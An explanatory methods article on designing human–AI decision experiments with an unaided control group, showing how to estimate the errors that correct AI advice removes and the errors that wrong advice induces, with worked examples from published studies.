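# Using an unaided control group to separate the errors AI advice corrects from the errors it causes

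## Why compare people with AI advice against people without it

Research on human–AI decision-making studies decisions that a person makes with a computer's advice and is responsible for. For example, a prison official sees a risk score before rating an inmate, or a border guard sees a software verdict on whether a face matches a passport. Such advice prevents some mistakes and causes others, and researchers want to count both. One way is to run a controlled experiment that randomly assigns participants to answer the same questions with the AI's advice (the assisted group) or without it (the unaided group, or control arm). Researchers need the unaided group to see how often people make mistakes without the advice.

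In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants in invented criminal cases. In one case, a participant reads seven witness statements that point to innocence, five of them clearly and two less so. A supposed AI system then wrongly rates the probability of guilt as high. Asked to choose between high, medium and low, the participant also chooses high. The AI may have misled this person, but the participant may also have distrusted the witnesses and would then have chosen the same answer alone. Among the people who judged such a case before seeing the AI's wrong rating, 25 of 74 got it wrong, compared with 48 of 76 among those who saw the rating first. The advice evidently did harm, but it is impossible to tell from any one of those 48 people's records whether the advice caused the error or the person would have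 made it anyway.

The most common measures also don't show whether AI advice corrected errors or caused them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, 16 of which report the accuracy of people's final decisions. If assisted participants answer 80% of the questions correctly, they might have answered 70% or 90% correctly alone. Counting only the questions on which the AI was wrong doesn't solve this problem, because people also get hard questions wrong without help.

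Eight of the 22 experiments report how often people agreed with the AI. Agreement can overstate the influence of advice, since a person and a program can reach the same wrong answer independently. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. Where the AI's prediction was wrong, 25.58% of the answers people gave before seeing any advice already matched it. Agreement can also understate influence. When Agudo and colleagues displayed a wrong AI rating and asked participants to confirm or change it, only 25 of 150 gave the same rating as the AI. Another 67 chose "medium", which was also wrong. In the group that had judged the case beforehand, the number of correct answers fell from 49 to 32 after the rating appeared, although only 10 people agreed with it.

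### What random assignment supplies

An item is a single question with a known right answer, such as a question about one defendant or one pair of faces. We call it an AI-right item if the AI's advice on it is correct and an AI-wrong item otherwise. Each item has the same label in both groups, so an unaided participant can answer an AI-wrong item without knowing that any advice existed.

Each person has two possible results on each item, one with the advice and one without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. On an AI-wrong item, the advice causes an error only if the person would have answered correctly alone but answers wrongly with the advice. The participant who chose "high" did so with the advice and never judged the case without it. Asking the same person about the same case again would not supply the missing result, because that person now knows the AI's verdict.

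Random assignment lets us estimate how a group would have done without advice, though not how any one person would have. Assignment doesn't depend on whatever makes someone likely to fail an item alone, such as poor eyesight, haste or a low opinion of witnesses. People who would fail alone therefore end up in both groups in roughly equal proportions, and these proportions tend to be closer when the groups are larger. The unaided group's error rate on an item thus estimates the rate the assisted group would have had on that item without advice. The difference between the two groups' error rates, after allowing for chance, is the effect of the advice. It appears as corrected errors on AI-right items and as induced errors on AI-wrong items, and both are net figures for a group.

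Participants who choose whether to see advice do not provide this comparison. In one of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 80 people judged 160 pairs of faces and, for half of the pairs, could call up the AI's prediction with a keypress. They did so on 26.51% of those trials. When the AI was wrong, they did better on pairs where they had not asked for its prediction than on pairs where it appeared automatically. The absence of advice probably does not explain the whole difference. The researchers infer that people tended to ask when they were unsure, so the pairs they judged without asking were probably easier.

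Agudo and colleagues did assign people at random, and their first experiment comes close to a comparison with an unaided group. It gave every participant two AI-right cases and then one AI-wrong case. Of the people who saw the AI's rating before judging, 63.2% judged both AI-right cases correctly, against 35.1% of those who judged before seeing it. Seeing the rating first therefore helped on the first two cases, although it did harm on the third. The people who judged first are an imperfect stand-in for an unaided group, because by the third case they had already seen the AI's ratings of two earlier defendants and could expect another.

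### Asking each person for a first answer

Most researchers instead ask each participant for a first answer, show the advice, and then ask for a final answer. Raees and Papangelis found this sequence in 20 of their 22 experiments, while only about five measured the effect of advice on accuracy against a condition with no advice.

Recording people's answers before and after they see the advice is attractive because it shows who changed their mind, on which item and in which direction, which a comparison of two groups never does. It shows who gained by switching from a wrong answer to a right one after correct advice, and who lost by switching from right to wrong after wrong advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to collect the first answer. An experimenter who has both the person's own prediction and the AI's can calculate how well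 the best combination of the two would perform, and use that as a benchmark for what people actually achieve. The paper assumes that people form their own prediction, which rules out participants who merely copy the advice.

Outside the laboratory, some people merely copy the advice. Asking them for their own answer before they see the advice makes them think about the question, so designers of decision aids have proposed it as a remedy, called cognitive forcing. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment on choosing meals by Buçinca and others, in which people who decided before seeing wrong advice were more accurate, and followed it less, than people who saw it immediately. They also describe an experiment by Green and Chen on predicting how defendants would behave before trial, in which people who judged both before and after seeing the algorithm's advice were the most accurate. If asking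 for a first answer has such effects, an experiment that relies on it measures how people use advice after answering on their own, which may differ from how they use it in ordinary work.

Agudo and colleagues' own results support this worry less than one might expect. One group confirmed or modified the AI's rating and then gave a judgment with the rating off the screen. The other group judged first, then confirmed or modified the rating. While the wrong rating was on the screen, 43.2% of those who had judged first answered correctly, compared with 34.2% of the other group. With 150 people and one AI-wrong case each, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.256).

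The second experiment was larger and used clearer evidence. In it, 260 people judged nine cases, three of them AI-wrong, and the separate judgment used a scale of guilt from 0 to 100. Judgments made before the wrong advice were again better. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, the average guilt rating was 18.1 before the advice and 28.2 after it. When they pointed to guilt, it was 79.8 before and 70.8 after. On AI-right cases, the order made no clear difference this time. Giving an earlier judgment did not protect people once they saw the wrong rating. Of those who gave a first answer, 31.3% answered all three AI-wrong cases correctly, compared with 29.5% of those who did not. In this task, asking for a first answer seems to have had little effect, good or bad, on how people used the advice.

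Kokje and colleagues conclude from three experiments, with 80, 77 and 86 participants, that delayed or optional advice can reduce overreliance (accepting wrong advice) while increasing underreliance (rejecting correct advice). Only the third experiment asked participants for an answer before showing them advice. Its 86 participants each judged 120 pairs of faces in three blocks of 40: one with no advice, one with the AI's prediction beside the faces from the start (concurrent advice), and one in which they answered first and saw the prediction only if it contradicted them. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. People did better in both blocks with advice than in the block without it. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two advice blocks, but people made different kinds of errors in them.

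| Share of all decisions in the block | Concurrent advice | First answer, then advice on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted wrong advice after seeing it | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Gave the AI's wrong answer first, so saw no advice | none | 1.92% |
| All wrong answers on AI-wrong items | 2.12% | 2.82% |

By the researchers' own classification, overreliance and underreliance both fell in this experiment when people answered first. The summary's claim of a trade-off is based more on the other two experiments, and on the finding that people who saw the AI contradict them followed it less often. That last comparison is uneven, because the first-answer block showed advice only to people who had already committed to the opposite view.

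The bottom row matters more for the choice of method. AI-wrong items made up 7.5% of the pairs, so its figures correspond to errors on about 28% of those items with concurrent advice and about 38% when people gave a first answer before seeing the advice. Before any advice, the error rate on these items was about 26%. By this estimate, the wrong predictions added only two or three percentage points of error when they appeared from the start, and twelve when they contradicted a first answer. Almost all the errors that the concurrent block counts as overreliance would therefore have happened without the advice. These estimates are rough because each person saw only three AI-wrong items per block, but the difference in accuracy on those items between the two blocks was statistically significant.

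Kokje and colleagues attribute the worse result to people whose wrong first answer matched the AI's, so that they were never contradicted. They report that the first-answer block does better when those cases are excluded. But the exclusion removes people who fail an item alone from one block and keeps their counterparts in the other, where the AI's wrong prediction would have confirmed their error, so it cannot show that answering first helped. A safer reading is that the procedure changed how people used the advice, though not in the direction one would expect from the idea of cognitive forcing. Most experiments with a first answer show the advice to everyone, which may well have a different effect.

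First answers can also stop being independent of the AI. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose 120 fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, each time before and after AI advice. For half of the patients, the advice came from a model whose training data contained far too many cases of dengue. Over those trials, participants became more likely to choose dengue even in their first answers. The researchers added this analysis after registering their plan, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, later first answers already reflect some of the AI's influence, which a comparison of first and final answers will miss. The researchers also point out that when the first answer and the advice agree, no one can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

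### The control group in automation research

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used an unaided comparison group well before the current interest in AI, in an experiment published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) calls it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's aid. The same article, however, mentions another study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, against 25% of pilots with paper checklists. The 25% matters because those pilots took the same action without the automation.

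*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the 1999 experiment in detail. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka and colleagues told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the other instruments were always accurate. The other half had only the instruments.

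Both groups faced the same 100 events during the flights. The aid gave correct directions on 88, wrong directions on six and none on six. On the six events without directions, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, which does not match the paper's own average. This may be a slip, since students followed the wrong directions 65% of the time.) Without the unaided group, those misses might have been attributed to the ordinary inattention of bored students. The aid helped on the 88 events with correct directions, where students with it averaged 83.03 correct responses and students without it averaged 71.85.

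Skitka did not compare the groups on the six events where the aid gave wrong directions, because the unaided students had no directions to follow. Students with the aid followed the wrong directions 3.92 times on average. Unaided students could still respond correctly or incorrectly to the same events, and the published totals allow a rough estimate of how they did. They averaged 83.68 correct responses over all 100 events. Subtracting their 71.85 correct responses on events where the aid gave correct directions and their 5.82 on events where it was silent leaves about six, so they must have handled nearly all of the six wrong-direction events correctly. The aid thus corrected about eleven errors per student and induced about six, but the overall scores of 88.67 with the aid and 83.68 without it show only the net gain of five.

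## Calculating the errors corrected and the errors caused

The estimate for Skitka's flight simulator came from comparing students with and without the aid, first on events where the aid's directions were right and then on events where they were wrong. Any experiment with an unaided group allows the same calculation. It starts from four averages, which are each group's share of correct answers on items where the advice is right and on items where it is wrong.

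| Share of correct answers | AI-right items | AI-wrong items |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted group | a | c |
| Unaided group | b | d |
| Difference | corrected errors = a − b | induced errors = d − c |

The two subtractions are done in opposite orders so that both results are positive when right advice helps and wrong advice harms. Either result can be negative. A correct answer with a confusing explanation might mislead more people than it helps, and a wrong answer might be so odd that people reconsider the question.

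Now suppose that the AI is right on a share p of the items. The assisted group's overall accuracy is p × a + (1 − p) × c, and the unaided group's is p × b + (1 − p) × d. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

average effect = p × corrected errors − (1 − p) × induced errors

The average effect can therefore be zero even when the advice changes people's answers. Suppose the AI gets 80 of 100 questions right. If right advice raises accuracy on those 80 from 70% to 80%, each person gives eight more correct answers on average. If wrong advice lowers accuracy on the other 20 from 60% to 20%, each person gives eight fewer. The advised and unaided groups then both score 68% overall, so the totals show neither effect.

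Real data can come close to this. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. Subtracting their published estimates from one another gives about 5.5 points of corrected errors and 5.3 points of induced errors. Advice still raised accuracy by about three points on average, because the AI was right in 77% of cases. With an AI that was right half the time, the same two effects would have cancelled almost exactly. (In six of the ten datasets the same people judged the same cases with and without advice, so these figures don't come purely from separate groups.)

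*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides a cleaner case. In its first study, 359 people answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned 121 people to work alone and 238 to have a chatbot in the survey that they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random for each question. Every question was an AI-right item for some people and an AI-wrong item for others, so the same unaided average is the baseline for both columns.

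| Share of correct answers | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted group | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Unaided group | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| Difference | 25.2 points corrected | 14.3 points induced |

Based on the published standard errors, each difference has a margin of error of about 4.6 points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because seven answers from one person provide less information than seven answers from different people. Both differences measure the effect of having access to the chatbot, since the assisted averages include everyone who had it, though people consulted it on only a little over half of the questions.

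### Changing the AI's accuracy

The chatbot was right about half the time, so the average gain was 0.5 × 25.2 − 0.5 × 14.3, or about 5.5 points. Few people would choose an AI that is wrong so often, but we can use the formula to forecast the gain from a more accurate one by changing p and keeping the other two numbers the same. At 90% accuracy, the gain would be 0.9 × 25.2 − 0.1 × 14.3, or about 21 points.

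One can also ask how accurate the AI must be to do no harm on average. Setting the average effect to zero and solving for p gives:

break-even accuracy = induced errors ÷ (corrected errors + induced errors)

For Shaw and Nave's first study, the break-even accuracy is 14.3 ÷ 39.5, or about 36%. The published standard errors give a range of 26% to 46%. The central estimate is below the 45.8% that people scored alone, so a chatbot somewhat less accurate than its users might still have raised their scores. This is possible because people did not adopt the chatbot's right and wrong answers equally. If they had blindly adopted its answer on a fixed share of the questions, the break-even accuracy would have equalled their own accuracy.

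These forecasts assume that people would use the advice in the same way if its accuracy changed, so that right advice would still correct 25.2 points and wrong advice would still cause 14.3. But people who notice that an AI is usually right may rely on it more, which would increase both figures. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) starts from the prediction that people use an AI less after seeing more errors, and less still if the errors are on easy tasks. In Shaw and Nave's first study, though, participants' confidence did not clearly fall when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. Nobody told them which answers were wrong, and half a dozen questions may be too few to learn how good a chatbot is without that feedback.

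The other reason is that a more accurate AI makes different mistakes. Shaw and Nave's chatbot erred at random, and its wrong answer was always the tempting one. A real system that is right 90% of the time will probably fail on particular kinds of questions, and its wrong answers may be easier or harder to spot.

How much each kind of error affects the forecast depends on p, the AI's accuracy. At 90% accuracy, doubling the induced errors would lower the forecast by only 1.4 percentage points, whereas correcting ten percentage points more of the errors would raise it by nine. The forecast for a very accurate AI therefore depends almost entirely on how readily people accept correct advice. The forecast for an AI that is usually wrong depends mostly on how many errors its advice induces.

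### Percentage points and shares

Right advice could only correct answers that people would have got wrong unaided, which were 54.2% of the total. It corrected 25.2 points of these, or about 46% (25.2 ÷ 54.2). Wrong advice could only spoil the other 45.8%, which people would have got right. It spoiled 14.3 points of these, or about 31% (14.3 ÷ 45.8).

Economists who study advertising and political news use the same rescaling. In *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, Jun and Lee (2018) define the persuasion rate as the share of people who act as a message urges, among those who would not have done so without it. They exclude everyone else because a message cannot persuade people to do what they would have done anyway. They prove that the persuasion rate equals the message's average effect divided by the share of people who would not have acted without it, provided that everyone receives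 the message and it never causes anyone to do the opposite of what it urges.

Group averages cannot show whether the second condition holds. Right advice may have corrected more than 46% of the would-be errors while turning some right answers wrong, and the subtraction gives only the net change. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) derives the general result that, without this condition, the rescaled figure is a lower bound on the share who changed. The 46% and 31% are therefore net shares, and the gross shares could be larger.

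Whether to use points or shares depends on what is being asked, and Shaw and Nave's third study shows how much their results can differ. The 450 participants, recruited online, answered one randomly placed question without the chatbot and the rest with it. Some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each question whether they had been right. The others received neither bonuses nor feedback. The figures below are calculated from the published accuracies.

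| | First study | Third study, no bonus or feedback | Third study, bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct with right advice | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct with wrong advice | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Corrected errors | 25.2 points | 26.1 points | 16.8 points |
| Induced errors | 14.3 points | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |
| Net share of errors removed | 46% | 45% | 47% |
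| Net share of successes lost | 31% | 28% | 29% |
| Break-even accuracy | 36% | 31% | 53% |

Bonuses and feedback seem to have made the chatbot less useful and more harmful if the effects are measured in points, but they changed almost nothing in shares. The two measures differ because people with bonuses and feedback did much better alone, so they had fewer errors for right advice to correct and more correct answers for wrong advice to spoil.

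Someone deciding whether to give these people the chatbot needs the figures in percentage points, because they show how many answers will change. For the group with bonuses and feedback, the chatbot would have to be right about 53% of the time to be worth having, compared with 31% for the other group. The shares are more useful to a psychologist studying whether bonuses and feedback make people harder to sway. Shaw and Nave conclude that they do, because participants who consulted the chatbot rejected its wrong answers about twice as often with bonuses and feedback. But the shares were nearly constant, which suggests that people rejected more wrong answers mainly because they could solve more of the puzzles themselves.

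The third study's unaided figures are less reliable than the first's because each person gave only one unaided answer, often after using the chatbot on other questions. The gap between the two break-even points could also be due to chance.

Shares also become unstable when there is little room for change. If unaided people already get 98% of the AI-right items correct, a two-point improvement means either that the advice corrected every remaining error or that the difference is noise. Berger and colleagues met this problem because they rescaled case by case. In the three studies that used separate groups, they divided the difference between the groups on each case by the proportion of unaided people who disagreed with the AI, which they treated as the potential for change. They set the result to zero where all the unaided people already agreed with the AI, and also where the assisted group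 had moved away from the AI's answer.

This last rule pushes the average up when few people judge each case. Chance will make the assisted group look more persuaded than it was on some cases and less on others, and replacing the negative results with zeros discards part of the downward error but keeps all of the upward error. Rescaling the averages for the whole experiment, as in the table above, avoids this bias, though it gives more weight to the cases on which people had more room to change.

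### Using the unaided accuracy on the same items

Shaw and Nave could use one unaided average for both subtractions because the questions the chatbot got wrong were chosen at random. Most AI systems instead make mistakes of their own, often on questions that people also find hard. Using the overall unaided average in these subtractions is then a serious error, and an easy one to make, because many papers report only that average.

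Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions. Working alone, people get 70% of those 80 right and 40% of the other 20, for an overall accuracy of 64%. With the AI's advice, they get 85% of the 80 right and 30% of the 20.

| | Unaided accuracy on the same items | Overall unaided accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected errors | 85 − 70 = 15 points | 85 − 64 = 21 points |
| Induced errors | 40 − 30 = 10 points | 64 − 30 = 34 points |
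| Average effect | 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10 points | 0.8 × 21 − 0.2 × 34 = 10 points |

Using the wrong baseline more than triples the estimate of induced errors. It also inflates the estimate of corrected errors, and the two exaggerations cancel when the estimates are combined. The average effect is ten points with either baseline, so checking the parts against the total will not reveal the mistake.

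If people working alone are g points less accurate on AI-wrong items than on AI-right items, using the overall baseline inflates the estimate of induced errors by p × g and the estimate of corrected errors by (1 − p) × g. In the example, g is 30 points, so the estimates are inflated by 24 and 6 points. For a given positive g, the overestimate of induced errors grows with p, the AI's accuracy. If people find the AI-wrong items easier than the others, g is negative and the overall baseline understates both kinds of error.

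It is realistic for unaided people to be 30 points more accurate on questions the AI gets right than on questions it gets wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people and the model GPT-5-mini the same questions separately, covering science, fact-checking, long documents and the detection of deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the majority answer of a few unaided people was right on 49.9%. The model was wrong and the people were right on 8.9%. If these figures all describe the same questions, both were right on 41.0% (49.9 − 8.9). The people's accuracy was then about 60% where the model was right (41.0 ÷ 68.9) and 29% where it was wrong (8.9 ÷ 31.1).

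If the same people had then received the model's advice and ignored it, the correct calculation would show no effect. With the overall unaided average as the baseline, the advice would appear to correct about 10 points of error and cause about 21.

Berger and colleagues found the same tendency in their ten datasets. They tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person, who also sees no advice, settles any disagreement. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person gave the correct answer in 71% of cases. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person was correct in only 47% of cases, even though someone had already solved the case unaided. Evidently, some of the cases that are hard for AI are also hard for people.

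### When people can decline to answer

So far every answer has been either right or wrong. Many real decisions allow a third option, such as ordering another test or saying "I don't know". The subtractions still work, but a fall in correct answers no longer equals the rise in wrong ones.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could decline to answer. In Study 2, some of the 812 participants could request a suggestion recorded earlier from a language model. Nearly all of these suggestions were wrong. Among people with no money at stake, correct answers fell from 27.6% without AI to 10.0% with it, and abstentions fell from 17.3% to 1.4%.

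How to use these numbers depends on whether an abstention counts as not correct or is left out of the calculation. The paper defines correctness as each person's frequency of correct answers, which could mean either. Judging by the sample sizes, abstentions very probably count as not correct. If they were left out, anyone who declined all six questions would have no accuracy score, yet all 812 people remain in the accuracy analysis. In Study 3, where unaided people abstained on about a third or more of the questions, only one of 843 participants lacks a score.

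On that reading, the remaining answers were wrong, which puts the share of wrong answers at 55.1% without AI and 88.6% with it. Correct answers fell by 17.6 points and abstentions by 15.9, which together account for the 33.5-point rise in wrong answers. Induced errors are defined as the fall in accuracy, so they come to 17.6 points. Counting every additional wrong answer as an induced error would give a figure almost twice as large.

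The split describes only net changes. Some people who would have abstained may have answered correctly with AI, while others lost a correct answer. But the AI group answered more questions and got fewer right, so, as Marcoccia and colleagues conclude, the advice must have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. The 17.6 points probably understate the effect of wrong advice slightly, since two of the 18 recorded suggestions at least partly match answers that the researchers accepted.

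Studies 3 and 4 repeated the comparison with changes to the procedure. The table shows the groups without money at stake.

| | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, without AI → with AI | 27.6% → 10.0% | 27.8% → 10.5% | 27.1% → 7.2% |
| Abstained, without AI → with AI | 17.3% → 1.4% | 31.7% → 1.7% | 34.5% → 1.2% |
| Wrong, without AI → with AI | 55.1% → 88.6% | 40.5% → 87.8% | 38.4% → 91.6% |
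| Lost correct answers | 17.6 points | 17.3 points | 19.9 points |
| Lost abstentions | 15.9 points | 30.0 points | 33.3 points |

The loss of correct answers hardly varies, but the loss of abstentions doubles after Study 2. Only that study asked people to rate their confidence after each answer, and the researchers suspect that this encouraged them to guess. If so, the guesses were nearly all wrong, since unaided people answered many more questions in Study 2 without getting more right. The rise in wrong answers therefore depends heavily on how willing the unaided group is to abstain, and a small change to the questionnaire can alter that willingness.

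Dropping the abstentions would be worse. Among the questions people answered, accuracy fell from 33% to 10% in Study 2 and from 41% to 7% in Study 4. The apparent harm grows from 23 points to 34 between the two studies, mostly because unaided people in Study 4 declined more of the questions they could not answer. The calculation also loses the benefit of random assignment, because it compares the questions that unaided people felt able to answer with nearly all the questions in the assisted group.

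It is safest to report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and to combine them only with an explicit value for each. In the part of Study 2 that involved money, Marcoccia and colleagues had participants gain ten cents for a correct answer, lose ten cents for a wrong one and receive nothing for an abstention. With AI, correct answers fell from 33.4% to 17.3% and abstentions from 21.1% to 1.8%. At these values, the average person would lose about 7 cents over the six questions without AI and about 38 cents with it. A wrong answer costs 20 cents when it replaces a correct answer and 10 cents when it replaces an abstention. In medicine, a confident wrong diagnosis may be far worse than an admission of doubt, and the lost abstentions would then matter more.

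Jun and Lee face the same problem with voters, who can support a party, support its rival or stay at home. They suggest treating staying at home as a separate outcome and measuring persuasion among people who would have voted for the rival. For AI advice, this would mean measuring how many of the people who would have answered wrongly without it answer correctly with it, and doing the same separately for people who would have given no answer.

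The AI can also abstain. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, ChatGPT checked 40 political headlines, half of them true. It identified 90% of the false ones, but it answered "unsure" on 65% of the true ones and called another 20% of them false. Berger and colleagues, like the researchers who collected the data, count "unsure" as wrong, which gives the AI an accuracy of 52%. ChatGPT gave no verdict on about two-thirds of the AI-wrong items, so any errors induced on the AI-wrong items would mix the effect of hearing that an AI is unsure with the effect of false advice. Skitka avoided this by counting events where the monitoring aid was silent separately from events where it gave wrong directions.

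## Choosing the questions and fixing the advice

Each question's label, AI-right or AI-wrong, must not depend on anything participants do. If it depended on how someone worded a request to a chatbot, the researcher would be sorting the assisted group by a behaviour that the unaided group could not show, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

The simplest way to avoid this is to generate the advice once and show it unchanged to the whole assisted group. In all but the first of their studies, Marcoccia and colleagues used replies that a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, had written earlier. An experiment with saved advice measures only the effect of those replies on people's answers to those questions. Another reply might have had a different effect, since a single very convincing explanation can account for much of the effect on a question. Marcoccia and colleagues reduced this risk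 by saving three replies to each question and showing one at random.

If each question has only one saved AI answer, the questions the AI gets right are different from the ones it gets wrong. Comparing the assisted and unaided groups on each set is still valid, because both groups answer the same questions. But if wrong advice does more harm than right advice does good, the questions may be the cause, rather than how people treat advice. Researchers can rule this out by preparing a right and a wrong answer to every question and randomly choosing which one each assisted participant sees, as Shaw and Nave did. Any difference beyond chance between right-advice and wrong-advice trials is then due to the answers.

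A drawback of setting the advice in advance is that the researcher chooses the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave's experiment shows how people respond to a tempting wrong answer, but a more unusual one might have misled fewer people or more.

Researchers studying a real system can use the mistakes it actually makes. If the questions are a representative sample of the users' work, the results describe how that system would affect those users' accuracy. They are a poorer measure of people's susceptibility to wrong advice, because people often get the same questions wrong without help. In Xu and colleagues' data, for example, unaided accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong was 29%, so wrong advice could raise the error rate on those questions by at most 29 percentage points.

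The overlap also varies with the type of question. Xu and colleagues found that, in searches for facts, people did well on questions a single search could answer, while the model did well on questions that needed several linked searches. In conversations where an AI assistant might have a hidden aim, people detected social manipulation and the model detected technical threats. The estimate of induced errors will therefore depend on how many questions of each type the researcher includes.

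An experiment can use a model's real mistakes and still assign advice at random. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini each question 20 times and took its most common answer. When repeated answers to a question include both a right and a wrong one, a researcher could save both and show one at random. The experiment would exclude questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

### Why live chat breaks the comparison

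A chatbot that answers freely does not give everyone the same advice. One person pastes in the whole question, while another leaves out a condition that changes the answer. Marking each chat as right or wrong afterwards and comparing both sets with the unaided group can mislead, because whether the advice was right depends partly on the person who asked.

Suppose a chatbot has no effect because everyone ignores it. Half the participants are careful and half are hurried. On their own, careful people answer a certain question correctly 80% of the time and hurried people 40% of the time. Careful people also write better prompts, so the chatbot gives 80% of them the right answer, compared with 40% of hurried people. With 200 people in each group, we would expect the following results.

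| | Careful people | Hurried people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted, chatbot right | 80 | 40 | 80 of 120 (67%) |
| Assisted, chatbot wrong | 20 | 60 | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Unaided | 100 | 100 | 120 of 200 (60%) |

The subtractions give about 7 points of corrected errors and 10 points of induced errors, although the chatbot changed nobody's answer. Both figures arise because the people who got right answers from the chatbot were mostly careful and those who got wrong ones were mostly hurried. As with the wrong baseline, the two mistakes cancel in the average effect (0.6 × 6.7 − 0.4 × 10 ≈ 0).

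People also choose which questions to discuss. In an experiment in *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025), people's initial answers were correct on 53.7% of the questions they went on to discuss with a language model, compared with 76.7% of those where they saw the model's answer but did not discuss it. The model was also less accurate on the discussed questions, at 75.3% compared with 90.1%.

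Comparing people on the same questions would not remove this problem. Participants as a whole averaged 64.9% on the discussed questions, about 11 points more than the people who chose to discuss them. People evidently discussed questions they personally found difficult, so an unaided group's average on those questions would be too high a baseline.

A conversation may not have a single right-or-wrong label. *ChatBench* (2025) used GPT-4o to code conversations between people and AI models for whether the AI's first answer was correct, whether it gave more than one answer, and whether the user ever corrected it. In some conversations, the AI's last answer was wrong but the user still answered correctly. Some of those users may have spotted the mistake during the chat, and others may have already known the answer.

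Live chat does allow a fair comparison between everyone who had access to the chatbot and everyone who did not. Researchers can also estimate the effect of access separately for questions the model usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong, if they classify the questions beforehand, for example by asking the model each one many times in a standard wording. Some participants will get a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right, or the reverse. This makes the two estimates less distinct, but the groups with and without access remain comparable.

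### Controlling what a chatbot answers

Shaw and Nave's hidden instructions controlled only the live chatbot's answer to the current puzzle and its short rationale. The chatbot responded normally to anything else. Whether the answer would be right or wrong was chosen at random before the participant typed anything, so every trial was labeled as right or wrong advice, even if the participant never opened the chat. Leaving unopened chats out of the accuracy figures would bring back the selection problem, because the unaided group also includes people who would not have opened the chat.

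Hidden instructions do not always work. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, told GPT-4.5 to argue for assigned answers to several reasoning questions, and found that it had trouble defending some of the false ones coherently. If a chatbot drops its assigned false answer and states the correct one, the researcher should still count the trial as one with wrong advice. Participants who get a chatbot to do this are probably better informed than most, so relabelling their trials as ones with correct advice would again sort people by what they know. It is better to test the instructions before the experiment and to report how often they failed.

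In Study 1a by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants could send each question to a live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. In Study 1b, the same request brought up a saved reply instead. Access to AI sharply reduced the number of questions people declined to answer in both studies, so the failures do not explain that result. Participants in Study 1b could choose whether to ask, but they could not choose what to ask or follow up on the reply.

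Shaw thinks this kind of freedom matters. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that showing people an "AI-generated answer" differs from letting them decide whether, when and how to consult a live assistant. He recommends real, optional chatbots, so that researchers can see who opens the chat, what they ask and whether they follow the answer. Researchers should control only the accuracy of the answer under study.

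One of Jones and colleagues' experiments supports him. In it, 420 students gave first answers to 30 questions and then received advice on five. On the last of these five, the AI always argued against an answer that the student had got right and was very confident about. After a conversation with the AI, 42% of students switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% after a one-line message stating that answer. An experiment that only displays answers could therefore underestimate the harm a persuasive chatbot does. However, the one-line message gave no reasons, so some of the gap may be due to the explanation rather than the conversation. A saved answer with a good explanation might lead closer to 42% of students to switch.

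The format should match the product being studied. Saved text works well for a summary that appears above search results, since users see it without asking for it. The optional version is more realistic for a chatbot that people consult when they choose, but it measures only the effect of access.

### How many wrong answers to include

If an AI is right on 95 of 100 questions, the estimate of induced errors is based on only five questions. Including more questions that the AI gets wrong makes the estimate more precise, and the formula for the average effect can still use the AI's real accuracy. But participants may then learn that the AI is unreliable and treat its advice with more suspicion than they would at work.

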